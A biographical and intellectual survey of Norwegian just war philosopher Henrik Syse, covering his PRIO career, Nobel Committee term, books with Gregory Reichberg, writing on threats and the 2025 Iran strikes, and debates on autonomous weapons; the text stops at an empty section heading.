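# Henrik Syse: Norwegian philosopher of just war at the Peace Research Institute Oslo

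## Education, posts and public offices

Henrik Syse (born 1966) is a Norwegian philosopher who writes on the ethics of war. He joined the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), an independent institute, in 1997 and is a research professor there. Since 2009 he has been one of the two chief editors of the *Journal of Military Ethics*. From 2015 to 2020 he sat on the Norwegian Nobel Committee, the five-member body that awards the Nobel Peace Prize, and became its vice chair in 2017. Since 2020 he has also taken part in research projects on artificial intelligence in armed forces.

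Most of this work belongs to just war theory, a tradition of moral reasoning about war that has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* covers whether resorting to force is justified, and *jus in bello* covers what fighters may do once the war is under way. A state can meet one standard and fail the other, as when an army defends its country against invasion but deliberately shells civilians. Syse also draws on the broader traditions of natural law and virtue ethics. Natural law is the idea that morality and politics rest on standards that do not depend on human will or agreement. Virtue ethics starts from good character and judgment instead of rules or outcomes. A virtue ethicist studying soldiers will therefore ask what sort of person acts well under fire and how training might produce one.

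### Training in Oslo and Boston

Syse gives the fullest account of how he became a philosopher in a long interview with Bakkevig (2020), *Non-Pacifist Philosophy in Good Faith*. It happened partly by chance. He had passed the introductory philosophy exam that Norwegian students had to take, and had more than a year to wait before he could start the army's Russian course. One of his teachers, Arne Tuv, suggested that he fill the time with more philosophy. He read Hume and Augustine, then studied Russian in the army and at the University of Oslo from 1986 to 1988, added English, and took his bachelor's degree in 1989.

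That August he gave up the chair of the Oslo branch of the Young Conservatives and left for Boston College, a Jesuit university, as a Fulbright scholar. He enrolled in political science with an emphasis on political theory, although he says he more or less completed a master's programme in philosophy. Students of the political philosopher Leo Strauss had shaped the department, and they taught by close reading of old texts. Syse read Plato and Aristotle there, mostly in translation, and still regrets not taking the time to learn classical Greek.

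Syse received his master's degree in 1991 and returned to Oslo, where he joined a doctoral programme in ethics under the Research Council of Norway. The philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal chaired the programme. Its students all received a grounding in moral philosophy and also took interdisciplinary courses. Syse considers it one of the most valuable programmes Norwegian higher education has had. He completed his doctorate, on natural law, in 1997.

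### Recruitment to PRIO

The ethics programme also led to Syse's job at PRIO. Tom Eide, who ran the programme's secretariat, was in touch with PRIO's director, Dan Smith. Smith had started a project on international ethics and the ethics of war with money from the Ministry of Defence, but only he and the researcher Mona Fixdal were working on it. He wanted a senior researcher for one year, with any extension to be decided later. Syse got the telephone call in the second week of January 1997, before he had defended his thesis.

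Smith's interest in philosophy came from the Balkan wars. As Syse tells it, Smith thought that Europe had failed there morally as well as politically. The argument over armed intervention was fundamentally about whether it can be right to use force, which is the question of *jus ad bellum*. Politicians and political scientists might know international law, even the Geneva Conventions, but have no language for that question. When they did use moral language, Smith thought they used it badly. He and Fixdal wanted to find out whether the just war framework could help analyse current conflicts, and Smith saw a possible academic niche for PRIO. A thesis on natural law was useful preparation for this, because many of the major natural law thinkers, including Aquinas and Grotius, also helped to formulate just war theory.

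Syse tells a story about what just war language can do. In the autumn of 1990, he was told, a White House adviser with a doctorate on just war was frustrated that President George H. W. Bush could not persuade people that there was a just cause for fighting Saddam Hussein. The adviser wrote a memo on the subject, and the president began to use arguments from the just war tradition, particularly when he spoke to critical churches. The story describes a change of vocabulary, not policy, so a sceptic could read it as scholarship supplying better rhetoric for a decision already taken. Syse himself thinks academics improve political debate when they contribute concepts without serving power.

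PRIO was an institute of social scientists, and its staff discussed whether to bring Syse in. Nils Petter Gleditsch, a leading figure in its quantitative research, read the chapter on Aquinas in Syse's thesis and concluded that PRIO should have this kind of thinking. The difference in method remained, and Syse jokes that he and Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher who followed him to PRIO in 1998, fully understand fewer than half the articles in the *Journal of Peace Research*. Gleditsch holds that quantitative work comes first, because nobody can discuss the qualities of a thing before knowing what is there. Syse and others answer that conceptual work has to come first, because a researcher who counts wars has already decided what a war is.

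His politics might have been a greater obstacle. Few on the staff belonged to the Conservative Party, and Syse was no pacifist. He believes that the Second World War and the threat from communism showed the need for armed defence, and that this is compatible with a commitment to peace so long as the use of force is ethically justified. He still sees pacifism as a challenge to anyone prepared to take up arms, much as doubt challenges a believer. He also accepts that PRIO's commitment to peace guides which questions its researchers ask, though he thinks it should not make their research programmatic. He remembers his reception as warm from the start. He gave this friendly account to a PRIO colleague, but it has some practical support. For several years he and Reichberg ran a seminar on military ethics that brought PRIO veterans together with army officers, retired generals and people from the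 Norwegian Military Academy.

### Parallel posts

The one-year job became permanent, but Syse has kept it part-time and combined it with other work. Most of the dates below come from his PRIO staff profile, *Henrik Syse*. Those for the press commission and the later advisory work come from Norway Summit's conference biography, also titled *Henrik Syse*.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | Chief editor of *Tidens Tegn*, a political journal |
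| 1998–2001 | Member of the secretariat of the Government Commission on Human Values |
| 2001–2003 | Part-time associate professor of political science, University of Oslo |
| 2002–2005 | Postdoctoral fellow, University of Oslo |
| 2002–2016 | Member of the Norwegian Press Complaints Commission |
| 2005–2007 | Head of corporate governance, Norges Bank Investment Management; adviser there until 2009 |
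| 2009–2013 | Part-time associate professor, Norwegian Defence University College |
| 2009– | Chief co-editor, *Journal of Military Ethics* |
| 2015– | Part-time professor of peace and conflict studies, Oslo New University College (formerly Bjørknes) |
| 2015–2020 | Member of the Norwegian Nobel Committee |

Sources differ on when Syse became a research professor at PRIO. The profile gives 2015, but PRIO (2016) announced in October 2016 that its board had awarded him the rank in September, after an external evaluation. The announcement is probably more reliable because it was made soon after the decision.

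Syse helped to start the group working on ownership, governance and ethics at Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global. Business was not a wholly new subject for him, as PRIO lists him on a project about companies operating in conflict zones that ran from 2001 to 2004.

Teaching soldiers is closer to the centre of his work, and he has continued to lecture in military settings. He recalls speaking to a company the evening before it left for Afghanistan. Other Norwegian soldiers had by then caused a scandal by telling a magazine about going to Valhalla and about the fun of killing. Years later an officer told Syse that he had used words from the lecture in the field, and that the company had talked about virtues instead. The officer meant that soldiers should do their duty because of who they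 want to be, which is virtue ethics in a form that a company commander can use. This is one officer's memory, retold by Syse, so it cannot establish that the lecture changed anyone's conduct, but it illustrates what Syse is trying to do when he teaches.

### The *Journal of Military Ethics*

Syse's longest-running office outside PRIO's own research is his editorship of the *Journal of Military Ethics*, which publishes peer-reviewed articles on the moral side of military force. According to the publisher's page, *About this journal*, the journal covers both parts of just war theory, along with ethical issues in military training and the role of armed forces after a conflict. Articles may be theoretical, empirical or historical. PRIO has had ties to the journal since its founding in 2002, and Syse and Reichberg were associate editors from the first issue, but the institute neither owns nor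 runs it.

Its chief editors screen each submission and send those that pass to referees who do not know the author's name. They also write editorials about the field. In *What Should We Mean by 'Military Ethics'?* (2010), the two editors, Martin L. Cook and Syse, remarked on the range of things called military ethics, from finely made philosophical arguments to football coaches and beauty queens urging cadets to be good.

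Syse has shared the post of chief editor with two Americans: Martin L. Cook, who taught at the US Naval War College and served from 2010 to 2017, and his successor, James L. Cook of the US Air Force Academy. PRIO's profile still named Syse and James Cook as chief editors in August 2026, so they appear to still share the post, although the text was written before September 2025.

### The Norwegian Nobel Committee

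Alfred Nobel's will gave a committee of five people, elected by the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, the task of awarding the peace prize. According to *The Norwegian Nobel Committee*, members serve six-year terms and can be re-elected, and the committee reflects the strength of the parties. The lawyer Fredrik Heffermehl, a persistent critic of the committee, maintained that parliament introduced this party balance in 1948, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Nobel Committee catches more flak*. People often trace it to the will.

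Parliament holds elections every third year, alternately for two and three seats. It divides the vacant seats among the parties by arithmetic, the party groups concerned put forward candidates, and an election committee recommends them to the full assembly (Stortinget, 2011). So in practice, a party that is due a seat chooses who fills it.

The Conservatives won the 2013 election and so gained a second seat on the Nobel committee, at the expense of the Socialist Left. They chose Syse for it in November 2014. NewsInEnglish.no's *Syse tapped for Nobel committee* reported that the choice would help fend off complaints about a committee full of former politicians, since Syse had never held political office, although he came from a political family. His father, Jan P. Syse, had been Conservative prime minister in 1989–90. The report was not quite accurate, because Syse had held a minor local post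 on a municipal governing body after returning from the United States. He had also led the Oslo Young Conservatives in 1988–89 and served on a few committees, but he had no career in politics.

PRIO, his employer, later welcomed his selection for the Norwegian Nobel Committee as a choice of expertise over a political career. In October 2017, 19 professors asked the Storting to change how it elects committee members, so that the parties would name experts on peace or disarmament. Syse came close to the kind of member they wanted, but he was still chosen under the system that divides seats among the parties according to their strength in the Storting.

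The Nobel Committee made Syse vice chair on 2 May 2017, according to News Sniffer's copy of *Lawyer and Crime Novelist to Lead Nobel Peace Prize Committee*, a New York Times report. He replaced Berit Reiss-Andersen, who had signed as vice chair in February 2017 when she and Njølstad announced the death of the committee's chair in *Kaci Kullmann Five passes away*. Reiss-Andersen became chair that year, as *Behind the scenes of the Nobel Peace Prize* (2021) records. PRIO says Syse was vice chair for the last four years of his term, which would also mean 2017, but some lists of members give 2018. The later date may come from the committee's practice of electing its officers for each calendar year, a rule given in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra valgkomiteen om valg av medlemmer og varamedlemmer til Nobelkomiteen*, since 2018 was his first full year.

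#### Keeping the two roles apart

Before Syse accepted his nomination to the committee that awards the Nobel Peace Prize, he discussed it with Kristian Berg Harpviken, then PRIO's director. Harpviken had no objection, but to protect confidentiality he required Syse to keep his committee work separate from his PRIO work and colleagues. PRIO posted this policy on its website. Syse read the committee's papers at home. He could discuss a prize with colleagues only after it was announced, and even then he could only repeat the public reasons for it.

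The rule mattered all the more because PRIO's director publishes a personal shortlist for the prize. In 2018 PRIO put the Congolese physician Denis Mukwege and the Yazidi activist Nadia Murad at the top of that list, with a note that the institute has no affiliation with the prize. The committee then chose the same two people. Nothing suggests a leak, and the director had called the pair early frontrunners, but the coincidence would have been awkward to explain without a published rule. Syse concedes that the rule had limits. People he met through his research saw the Nobel title on his CV and probably had it in mind when they heard his remarks on foreign policy. He thought this was unavoidable because his job required him to talk about foreign policy.

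#### The 2018 prize as disarmament

Mukwege and Murad received the prize for their work against sexual violence in war. In the interview with Bakkevig, Syse argues that this work is directly connected to Nobel's wish to reward people who promoted disarmament and the elimination of armies, though the connection looks thin at first. He reasons that sexual violence is a weapon of war, so fighting it is work for disarmament and the two laureates fall within Nobel's will. He adds that the committee gave the same reason when it announced the prize, and that Mukwege had put the point more clearly than almost anyone.

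The argument depends largely on what "weapon" means. If it means hardware that a state can count and destroy, the argument fails, because sexual violence is conduct. If it covers any means armed groups use to gain their ends, the argument works well for cases in which commanders order or encourage rape as a strategy. Syse notes that perpetrators also act from other motives, and that they include peacekeepers as well as soldiers and civilians, but he calls sexual violence a weapon whatever its causes. A strict reader of Nobel's will would resist this, because it comes close to treating every grave wartime abuse as an armament. Heffermehl, one such reader, had suggested in 2017 that the Swedish Nobel Foundation might have no legal right to pay out the prize money if the committee failed to carry out Nobel's intentions.

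#### Departure

In 2017 the press tipped Syse as a future chair of the Nobel Committee, but he left at the end of 2020 after a single term. NewsInEnglish.no's *Changes loom on Nobel Committee* (2020) reported that he saw possible conflicts with his future plans and with his seat on the board of the AKO Foundation. Nicolai Tangen, the billionaire who had just taken over the sovereign wealth fund, had set up the charity. Kristin Clemet, a former Conservative minister, replaced Syse on the committee, and a commentator in *Aftenposten* objected that she was too close to the government. Syse has since become chair of the Alfred Nobel Norwegian Memorial Foundation. Harpviken, who wrote the rule that kept Syse's two jobs apart, went on to head the Nobel Institute, and PRIO promised a "watertight separation" in his case too.

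## From natural law to the ethics of war: the books and the work with Gregory Reichberg

Syse wrote his doctoral thesis on natural law and how that idea changed in the seventeenth century, when Thomas Hobbes and John Locke wrote about the rights of individuals. He had first wanted to work on medieval philosophy, but learning Latin would have taken years that his scholarship did not cover, and he could read Hobbes and Locke in English. The thesis became the book *Natural Law, Religion, and Rights* (2007) ten years after he completed it.

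### Strauss, Voegelin and the thesis

The problem came from Leo Strauss (1899–1973), whose students had taught Syse at Boston College. Syse met it mainly through Ernest Fortin, a theologian and Augustinian monk who had known Strauss well. Strauss thought the history of natural law contains a break. Plato, Aristotle and later Aquinas looked for an order of right and wrong that holds regardless of what anyone wants and gives people duties. Hobbes and Locke started instead from the individual's natural rights, above all the right to preserve his own life, and derived obligations from those rights. They kept the old vocabulary, so the change looked like a continuation. Strauss traced the beginnings of the break to Machiavelli and counted the medieval philosophers among the ancients, according to a review in the Claremont Review of Books.

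Whether Strauss was right matters because the American Declaration of Independence and the UN's declaration on human rights both descend from the modern version. Strauss feared that individual rights without a larger law lead to relativism and finally to a Hitler or a Stalin who promises to satisfy every human wish. His students therefore called for a return to the ancients. In the interview with Bakkevig, Syse also gives the opposite view, that modern rights protect freedom and that the older doctrines were superstitious and authoritarian. He leaves open whether there was a break at all.

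Syse could not accept Strauss's account of philosophy. For Strauss, anyone who accepts religious revelation submits to a truth above human reason and so gives up philosophy. A thinker has to choose between Athens and Jerusalem. Syse objected that this puts aside the human experience of belonging to a larger reality, which he thinks philosophy should take seriously. He also saw a danger on Strauss's own terms. Philosophers who rely on reason alone may discover that they cannot establish what is right, and may then decide to hide this from everyone else. Many of Strauss's students believe that this was his real teaching.

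A fellow student sent Syse to Eric Voegelin (1901–1985), another refugee from Nazism, who had debated these questions with Strauss by letter. Voegelin used Plato's word *metaxy*, meaning "in between", to describe how people live in a tension between a physical world where everything changes and something permanent that they can sense but not grasp. Myths, scriptures and philosophical works all record that experience, so a reader can study one kind without rejecting the others. Voegelin also gave up the idea of returning to an earlier philosophy. VoegelinView's *Eric Voegelin and Leo Strauss on the Natural Law* explains that Strauss thought a philosopher of an earlier age might simply have been right, whereas Voegelin thought old ideas cannot be simply true in present circumstances, even though human nature stays the same. A drawback of Voegelin's approach is that it offers little to a person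 who has no sense of anything permanent, whereas such a person can still test an argument of Aristotle's.

In the book, Syse reinterprets Hobbes and Locke by comparing them with older models of law and rights, from Aristotle and Aquinas to the late medieval theologians John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham, and he gives religion a central place throughout. If theologians like Scotus and Ockham were already rethinking law and rights in the fourteenth century, the change was more gradual than Strauss's break between ancients and moderns suggests. Syse's reading of Locke in a later article, *Religious ethics, Christianity, and war* (2009), also suggests continuity. He traces natural rights to the belief that God created human beings in his own image, and names Locke as one of the foremost thinkers to make this a Christian argument with consequences for conduct in war.

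Scholars still disagree about the break. Kody Cooper, whose 2018 book is the subject of VoegelinView's *Thomas Hobbes*, reads even Hobbes as a natural law theorist. Seagrave, whom Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses in *The Foundations of Natural Morality*, accepts that there was a break but draws on Locke to argue that natural law and natural rights are compatible.

### A case for limited war

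Natural law leads easily to the ethics of war, as it did for Augustine, Aquinas and Grotius. If some standards do not depend on human will, a ruler cannot suspend them by declaring war, and they apply to both sides. *Hearts, minds and morals*, a 2007 review in Times Higher Education, concludes from this that little in just war thinking is distinctively Christian, since it assumes that people of any belief can make basic moral judgments. Syse agrees that Thucydides, Plato and Cicero came before the Christian thinkers, and that other religions have their own traditions. But in the 2009 article he argues that Christian theology gave the idea of just war much of its content, and in doing so he makes a case against pacifism.

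The case starts from the premise that killing is wrong unless something justifies it. But the Hebrew scriptures distinguish private killing from killing in a war under legitimate authority, and Christians inherited the distinction. Syse thinks early Christians looked like pacifists mostly because political power was not their concern, and that once they held it, they had communities to defend.

He then uses theology to set limits on the wars he considers permissible. Augustine taught that the rise and fall of empires has no direct bearing on salvation, so war is a secular tool and no victory is holy enough to excuse what an army does to win it. Killing also endangers the killer morally. Augustine worried less about death in battle than about cruelty and the lust to dominate, and some early medieval Christians had to do penance even after killing in a just cause. Finally, all people are sinners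 and anyone may receive grace, so no enemy is absolutely evil.

Like the historian James Turner Johnson, Syse thinks the just war tradition contains a presumption against injustice. He rejects the popular view that it contains a "presumption against war", by which he means the belief that war is always an evil, though sometimes the lesser one. In his view, a defensive war can be right, not just excusable, although the killing in it always needs justification.

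The Crusades and the Spanish conquest of South America are obvious counterexamples. Syse replies that they do not represent the main line of just war thought. That may be true of the texts, but it also suggests that the texts had little influence on Christians who commanded armies. A pacifist would probably object earlier in the argument, to the distinction between private and public killing. If human life gets its worth from God, a ruler's order does not obviously reduce that worth. Syse answers that a community needs to defend itself, which is an argument from necessity that relies little on theology.

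### Reichberg and the joint books

Gregory Reichberg brought to PRIO a knowledge of medieval thought that Syse had not had time to acquire. He is a philosopher with a doctorate from Emory University, according to New York Encounter's *Gregory M. Reichberg*, and he had held posts at Fordham and the Catholic University of America. Syse got to know him through Torstein Tollefsen, who teaches medieval philosophy in Oslo, and Syse recommended him to PRIO. The two ran their seminar on military ethics and began a series of books.

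Reichberg's main solo work is *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace* (2017). The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* found two approaches in it: the first half treats just war as part of Aquinas's account of the virtues, while the second discusses self-defence, preventive war and similar topics in more legal terms. According to PRIO, Reichberg has also led dialogue work involving Iran, Iraq and Lebanon. He has belonged to the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences since 2016.

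The first of the joint books is Reichberg, Syse and Begby's *The Ethics of War* (2006), an anthology of nearly 700 pages. Endre Begby, the third editor, is a philosopher who had worked full time at PRIO from 2000 to 2002. The texts range from Thucydides to Kofi Annan, and the editors introduce each one and explain its setting. Vreÿ (2006), reviewing the book for a South African military journal, lists the four questions behind the selection: whether people can take part in war without ruining their moral character, when they may start a war, how they may fight it, and what will make the peace last. Much writing on just war begins with the second question, while the first belongs to virtue ethics.

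*The Ethics of War* includes realists, pacifists and Kant's followers, but most of it covers just war theory. Reviewing the book for *Peace News*, Curnow (2006) thought the texts showed that the tradition is flexible, although its opponents describe it as a fixed and archaic set of principles. He particularly valued the neglected authors and the first translations. The Times Higher Education reviewer praised the book highly but saw some truth in the complaint that the just war criteria are general enough to justify almost any war, and noted that some wars given moral justifications at the outset later looked unjustified.

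While preparing the anthology, Syse and his colleagues found a text on war from around 1400 by Christine de Pizan, one of the less familiar authors in the collection. Syse considers it one of the best summaries of the ethics of war from its period. Widows in her day could earn money by writing, usually poetry, and she chose to write about knights and war. He uses her example to remind students how many people's thoughts are missing because they had no chance to write them down, and he calls the shortage of women's voices a weakness of the tradition.

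She appears again in Syse and Reichberg's *Ethics, Nationalism, and Just War* (2007), a two-part essay collection. The medieval part includes Syse on Augustine, and Reichberg on whether Aquinas's ethics contains a presumption against war, an idea Syse rejected two years later. The second part covers nationalism, humanitarian intervention, preventive war, war crimes and genocide. Syse and Reichberg wrote its chapter on protecting the natural environment in wartime, a topic that had received less attention because of the war on terror. The argument for combining the two parts is that medieval writers still help with modern cases, so the book's success depends on how well the second part uses the first.

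Vreÿ's main criticism of the 2006 anthology was that it stayed within the Western Christian tradition, as its editors admitted. Reichberg and Syse's *Religion, War, and Ethics* (2014) largely makes up for this. It collects scriptural, theological and legal texts from Judaism, three branches of Christianity, Sunni and Shiite Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism, Sikhism and the traditions of East Asia. For each, it covers when war is permissible, what limits apply to fighting, and whether there are sacred reasons for war. Specialists compiled the chapters, with Reichberg and Robert Araujo responsible for Catholicism. Nicole Hartwell assisted with the volume and wrote the introduction with Syse. In it, they point out differences that make religions hard to compare, such as whether people live once or many times, and whether a faith has a fixed set of holy texts.

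Syse and Reichberg presented the book in East and West Jerusalem in the summer of 2014, just before the Gaza war, when people at the Tel Aviv airport were talking about missiles that could reach it. They told their audiences that anyone proud of a peaceful teaching in their own religion can be sure that other religions have something similar, and that anyone shocked by another religion's texts will find similar texts in their own. This is a sensible rule for conversation, though no selection of texts could prove it.

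When Bakkevig asked whether religion can cause war, Syse said yes, though he regretted it, because as a believer he would have preferred to blame people who twist religion for their own ends. But he said religion is seldom the only cause, and some of the wars it helped to drive might have happened without it. He added that religion has also restrained war, by reminding people that politics is not the most important thing in life and by contributing to international law. Syse accepts that most fighters in history could not read and heard only adapted pieces of scripture in speeches. This limits what a sourcebook can show about why people fought. He values such texts chiefly as a check on those who quote them, and he trains students to ask politicians who claim the support of tradition whether they are sure.

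### When a state may threaten force

The UN Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it, but just war writers had said little about threats outside the debate on nuclear deterrence. Reichberg had begun to address the subject in a 2005 chapter, *‘Unterzeichnen Sie oder wir werden Sie bombardieren!’* ("Sign or we'll bomb you!"). With funding from the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he and Syse returned to it in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), which illustrates their method. They define the act, distinguish its types, and then apply the just war criteria to it.

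They define a threat as telling someone that you will intentionally harm them, or let harm come to them, unless they do or refrain from doing something. A threat therefore combines a commitment with an order, and a warning contains neither. They borrow an example from the philosopher Martin Gunderson. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her. If he says he will do it intentionally, he is threatening her.

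They take the distinction between deterrent and compellent threats from the economist Thomas Schelling. A deterrent threat is meant to stop someone from starting something, and the side that makes it can simply wait. A compellent threat is meant to make someone act, as when George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. It often has to begin with some actual harm, and economic sanctions are a common form of it. Compellence needs a stronger justification because people are already suffering while the threat is in progress.

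Reichberg and Syse then list seven requirements for a legitimate threat and match them to the criteria for a just war.

| Requirement | Just war criterion |
|---|---|
| The target has knowingly done a serious wrong, or shown signs of planning one | Just cause |
| The matter is grave enough to warrant a threat | Just cause |
| The threatening party has the standing to make it and a legitimate reason to be involved | Legitimate authority |
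| The aim is a stable peace for everyone involved | Right intention |
| The target can understand the threat | Open declaration |
| New demands do not follow once the target complies | Proportionality |
| The penalty would not break the laws of war or human rights conventions | Proportionality and *jus in bello* |

If a state has just cause to use force, it normally has just cause to threaten it, since the threat does less damage. It may even have a duty to threaten first, because war should be a last resort. The exception is when a threat would make things worse, for example by prompting a warlord to speed up a massacre before the intervention comes.

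The harder problem is whether a state may threaten something it would be wrong to do. Reichberg and Syse argue that if one country badly damages another through unfair trade, which does not justify war, the victim may not threaten to attack, even in the hope of never having to. Unless the threat is a bluff, the state has decided to attack if the other side does not give way, and a conditional decision to do wrong is itself wrong, though much less wrong than the act. They apply this to Donald Trump's 2017 promise of "fire and fury" if North Korea made further nuclear threats. In their view, words alone are not a just cause for a massive attack, so he should not have threatened one, at least if he meant it.

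Gregory Kavka, an American philosopher, had argued the opposite about nuclear deterrence in the 1980s. People usually intend an act because they want to do it or want what it will bring, but someone who threatens retaliation in order to deter forms the intention so that the occasion to act on it never comes. Kavka concluded that such an intention, even to do something evil, can be permissible when it prevents a much greater harm.

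Reichberg and Syse reply that whoever makes the threat accepts having to carry it out if it fails. This mostly restates the disagreement, since Kavka knew that and thought the benefit could outweigh it. Their stronger second reply is that a credible threat requires weapons, plans and people prepared to use them, and these remain in place, so a later leader might use them or a miscalculation might lead to their use. But the strength of this argument depends on how likely such a failure is, so it cannot support an absolute rule. Reichberg and Syse do not quite maintain one either, since they allow that a deterrent threat of disproportionate harm might be justifiable in an extreme case if it was very likely to work. They find it hard, however, to see any moral basis for threatening indiscriminate harm.

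The criteria drew more practical objections at a public discussion in New York in September 2018, recorded in Carnegie Council's *All Options Are on the Table* (2018). The United States had just left the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Gholamali Khoshroo, Iran's ambassador to the UN and a member of the panel, complained that the United States was punishing Iran and its trading partners for keeping to a deal the Security Council had endorsed. An editor at the journal that published the article asked whether the UN Charter was wrong to ban threats outright. Reichberg answered that the ban concerns the settlement of disputes, and that a state that may defend itself by force can presumably threaten to do so.

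Another member of the audience pointed out that nobody can apply the criteria objectively. Washington could call its own threats predictable and proportionate, and Tehran could deny it. Syse granted that people might read the case differently, but said that recent American demands had been so unclear that it was hard to know what Iran was supposed to do. He also suggested that the worst effects of sanctions on ordinary Iranians might be disproportionate. A third party can examine these reasons, but the criteria include no procedure for deciding who is right. Syse readily agreed with a questioner who thought that states acting together have a better claim to moral authority than one state alone.

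### The strikes on Iran in 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and the United States then bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In *Preventive war is wrong*, published on 23 June, Reichberg and Syse (2025) argued that the attacks lacked a just cause. They took the argument from Grotius. Without a just cause, a war is wrong even if it is proportionate and a legitimate government wages it as a last resort. Defence against an attack that is under way or imminent is a just cause, but war to prevent an attack that may come at some undetermined time is not, because nobody deserves punishment for a wrong they have yet to commit. Reichberg and Syse considered Israel's war preventive because it was a response to the possibility of a future Iranian bomb, and the United States had joined that war.

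Grotius knew that governments weigh the growing power of a rival, but he said this was a matter of utility, not justice, and found it abhorrent that "the possibility of being attacked confers the right to attack". His older contemporary Francisco Suárez called preventive war a pagan principle. He had in mind the Spartans, who attacked Athens before it could grow too strong. If every state followed their example, each would have a reason to strike first. The version in the National Catholic Reporter adds the First World War as a warning of where this leads.

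The most serious challenge came the same day from Edward Feser, an American philosopher in the same natural law tradition. He also rejects preventive war, and he recommends Reichberg's book on Aquinas for the history of the debate. In *Preventive war and the U.S. attack on Iran*, Feser (2025) nevertheless thinks Israel had a strong case. Iran had been in a state of war with Israel for years, its leaders had repeatedly threatened to destroy the country, and it was trying to get the weapon that would let them do so. Israel could therefore claim to be stopping an intended attack at a very early stage, which would make its strike preemptive. Feser does not extend this argument to the United States, because Iran could not threaten America's existence and Israel did not strictly need American help.

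Both sides accept Grotius's rule and condemn the American bombing, but they differ over what "imminent" means. For Reichberg and Syse it is mainly about time, while Feser accepts a declared intention and a growing capability instead of a specific date. His version takes into account that a state might have no chance to respond after a nuclear attack begins. But he concedes that Iran had no nuclear weapon and was not preparing a particular operation. If those circumstances can count as the start of an attack, a government could describe many preventive wars in the same way.

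Reichberg and Syse's comment does not address Feser's argument, and their earlier article makes it harder for them to dismiss. The article allowed a state to threaten another that had shown signs of planning a wrong, and said the threatened action would then have a "preventive character". By their own reasoning, a state may not threaten what it may not do. To reject Feser's argument, they would have to say that signs of a plan amount to more than a possibility, and the dispute would then depend on evidence about Iran's intentions. Their article noted that Iran's religious leaders had denied seeking nuclear weapons and had issued rulings against them, while Feser gives more weight to the threats.

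They also remark that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, apparently did not regard his country's nuclear arms as a sufficient deterrent. The point is awkward for them because they doubt that threatening indiscriminate harm is ever permissible. Negotiation fits their other views better, and in New York Reichberg had defended the 2015 agreement as a compromise in which neither side got everything it wanted.

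The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) reached a similar verdict on legal grounds, concluding that the Israeli strikes did not qualify as lawful self-defence. Other lawyers deny that imminence should decide the matter. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), which concerns the later operations of 2026, cites one argument that the United States and Iran were already in an armed conflict. If so, whether a new attack was about to begin is the wrong test. Feser had considered a version of this argument for the 2025 bombing and rejected it, because old skirmishes were not the reason the United States attacked.

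## The case for and against autonomous weapons

Syse came to autonomous weapons through the debate about drones. In November 2015 he took part in a panel at the Nobel Peace Center in Oslo in connection with the documentary *Drone*. The Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid reported that the panel worried about a future in which drones kill by algorithm, based only on a recognised face or suspicious behaviour. In January 2016 he took part in another Oslo debate, with Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch and the international lawyer Cecilie Hellestveit, on whether states should pre-emptively ban fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision.

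The same year, he sorted writers into optimists and pessimists in *Dronenes etikk* ("The ethics of drones"), a short chapter in a Norwegian anthology. Bredesen (2017) explains the division in *Når dronene våkner*, a review with the same title as the anthology. Optimists expect greater precision to reduce the harm war does to people, and conclude that armed forces have a duty to use these systems. Pessimists fear moral disengagement, in which people feel less about killing and have less control over it. The labels work best for disagreements about consequences, since someone could expect autonomous weapons to save lives and still think it wrong to use them.

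*Applying AI on the Battlefield* (Reichberg and Syse 2021) kept the labels for the practical arguments and added the arguments of principle. It appeared as a chapter in *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*, which Reichberg edited with Joachim von Braun, Margaret Archer and Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo. The book came out of a conference that the Vatican's academies of sciences and social sciences held in May 2019.

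The chapter is mostly a survey, and many of the articles it covers first appeared in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. As editor, Syse has published both sides of the debate. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, summarizes a paper then forthcoming in the journal, and its author thanks Syse for permission to share the ideas early.

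### A tool without agency

The chapter starts from Reichberg and Syse's view that AI is a tool, though the most sophisticated one yet made. It imitates human perception, memory and inference, and it can run in an autonomous mode, but it has no self-awareness and does not set its own goals. They conclude that it is not an agent in the proper sense, and that the people who propose, design, operate or direct a weapon are therefore responsible for any wrong that results from its use.

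They treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A homemade roadside bomb is automatic, because it goes off when something crosses a threshold. A precision-guided munition is automated, because it follows complex rules. The Israeli Harpy is autonomous, because it searches an area and destroys radar installations that nobody picked out beforehand. They add that people tend to call a machine autonomous when they do not understand how it works, and automated once they do. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, similarly complain that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by the term and what those technologies can do.

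Reichberg and Syse take a more practical distinction from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, based on the human's place in the "killing loop". With a human in the loop, the machine may find a target and propose an attack, but it attacks only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a supervisor vetoes it. With humans out of the loop, a person only switches the machine on. One weapon might run in all three modes. In practice, the second mode can become the third if attacks come faster than a supervisor can assess them.

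Reichberg and Syse's premise that autonomous weapons are tools implies that some human is responsible, but not which one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that it may be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for an attack neither could foresee, and absurd to blame the machine. The premise rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't settle whether blaming the programmer or the commander would be fair. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller call Sparrow's argument the most important one against killer robots, but they deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. They defend the weapons using just war theory, whereas earlier defenders had relied on good consequences. According to Bredesen, the legal writers in the Norwegian anthology thought that identifying a responsible party would be hard in practice but not legally impossible.

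### Arkin's case for robots

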